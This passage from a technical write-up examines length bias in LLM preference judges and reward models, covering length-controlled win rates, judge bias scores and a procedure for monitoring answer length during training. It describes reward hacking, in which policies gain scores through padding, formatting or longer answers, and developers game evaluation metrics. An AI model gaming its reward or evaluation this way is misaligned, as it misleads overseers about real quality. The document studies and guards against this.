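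*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs every model to produce some long and some short answers, which AlpacaEval doesn't check. If the policy above always writes one standard deviation more than the baseline, an ability of 0.41 with no length effect fits the data just as well as an ability of −0.2 with a φ of 0.8.

Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on φ, the length coefficient, to stop developers from gaming the correction by truncating bad answers. When the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of ability, this penalty shifts the estimate toward ability. If on-policy optimisation has made a policy's answers longer on nearly every prompt, the policy could therefore get credit for their length.

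Developers can still influence a model's length-controlled win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's rate between 23% and 29% by rescaling the length limits in its prompts.

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, together covering up to 1,000 words. To match lengths, they compared each answer with a reference from the same band. The table gives win rates for three sets of GPT-4 answers, each generated with a different prompt.

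| Prompt | People, usual references | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled rate for differing from human judgements by 7 to 24 points. The comparison is partly unfair, because people judged answers of unequal length, while the controlled rate estimates the result at equal length. Compared with human judgements at matched lengths, the controlled rate is off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, which is still a lot when two policies are close. The judge's rate at matched lengths is within about a point of the human rate. However, an answer written to fit a length band may be better or worse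 than one of natural length, and GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged them.

Matching response lengths can also show how much of a training gain remains when length is controlled. DPO raised the win rate of Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points at matched lengths.

### Judges that prefer long answers

If the judge favours long answers, win rate is an unreliable test of whether a length problem has been fixed, because it reflects both quality and length. It can fall when a good fix removes padding, or rise when a useless change adds it.

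The PARED results all depend on one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested that model and four others on 50 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias toward the longer answer |
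|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

A score of +0.24 means the longer answer would win at least 62% of comparisons that don't end in a tie, even though it was no better. With 50 pairs, the standard error is about 0.13, so the true bias could be close to zero or twice as large as measured.

Wiliński and colleagues present each pair of answers in both orders and count disagreements as ties, which controls for position but not length. However, a bias toward length doesn't explain the result of their direct comparison of frozen and refitted discriminators, because the policy trained with the refitted discriminator won with answers less than half as long as the other policy's.

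Most of the refitted policy's gain over supervised fine-tuning probably comes from something other than its longer answers. In a rough calculation that assumes the judge's bias in log-odds is proportional to the logarithm of the length ratio, a bias of +0.24 at a ratio of 2.8 would explain about a sixth of the gain, and a bias twice as large would explain about a third.

That source may not be better content. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a much larger bias of +0.72 toward answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content. The discriminator has no formatting feature, but the policy's formatting could still have changed during training. Google makes both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, which supplies the helpfulness ratings the discriminator uses, so the reward and the judge may share some preferences.

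A win is therefore most convincing when the judge's length bias favors the losing policy, as when a policy with shorter answers wins under a judge that prefers longer ones. GPT-4o's near-zero score makes it a reasonable judge for the adaptive method, whose answers were also shorter than those they beat. The evidence for PARED would be stronger with a second judge that has a different bias, or with human comparisons at matched lengths.

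### A procedure for monitoring length

Measurements have to start before training, while the designer can still correct the score cheaply.

1. Before training, decide for each kind of prompt whether length matters and what range is acceptable. Sample at least eight answers per prompt, then compute the within-prompt correlation and the standard deviations of length and score. Run the padding test on the score and on the judge, and condense some long answers as well. On held-out preference pairs, measure accuracy separately for longer and shorter preferred answers.
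2. During training, generate answers to the same fixed prompts at regular intervals. Record the mean length and its spread, the share of answers that reach the cap, and the within-prompt correlation. With a standard deviation of 200 tokens, 400 prompts give a standard error of 10 tokens. Repeat the padding test on current answers, because the slope may have changed. With a discriminator, also compute the AUC on current answers. Where a program can check correctness, track right and wrong answers separately.
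3. After training, compare the policy with its starting point at matched lengths, using two judges with different length biases. Have people compare some long answers with condensed versions that keep the main content.

| Reading | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Padding raises the score | The score rewards length itself | Correct the score, or charge per token and keep remeasuring the slope |
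| Longer answers score higher, padding gains nothing, and readers prefer the full answers to condensed ones | The extra length is useful | Leave the score alone, and cap length only to limit cost |
| Answers lengthen with no positive within-prompt correlation | The cause lies outside the score | Check how the loss treats length |
| AUC falls well below 0.5 as answers grow longer than the demonstrations | A frozen discriminator is out of date | Refit it, or delete length from its features |
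| AUC stays near 0.5, but readers dislike the length | The demonstrations have the wrong length | Delete length, or collect new demonstrations |
| Wrong answers become shorter than the shortest right one | A charge is too strong, or training favours brevity for another reason | Reduce the charge, or add the minimum-length correction |
| Some prompts get too much text and others too little | One length incentive covers different needs | Let the score depend on a length instruction or on the kind of prompt |
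| The win rate rises only with a judge that prefers long answers | The judge may be rewarding length | Rely on the matched-length comparison and human readers |

Several of these readings can appear together. For example, a padded answer may score higher while the loss also makes wrong answers longer. Changing one component at a time and repeating the same measurements shows which change worked.
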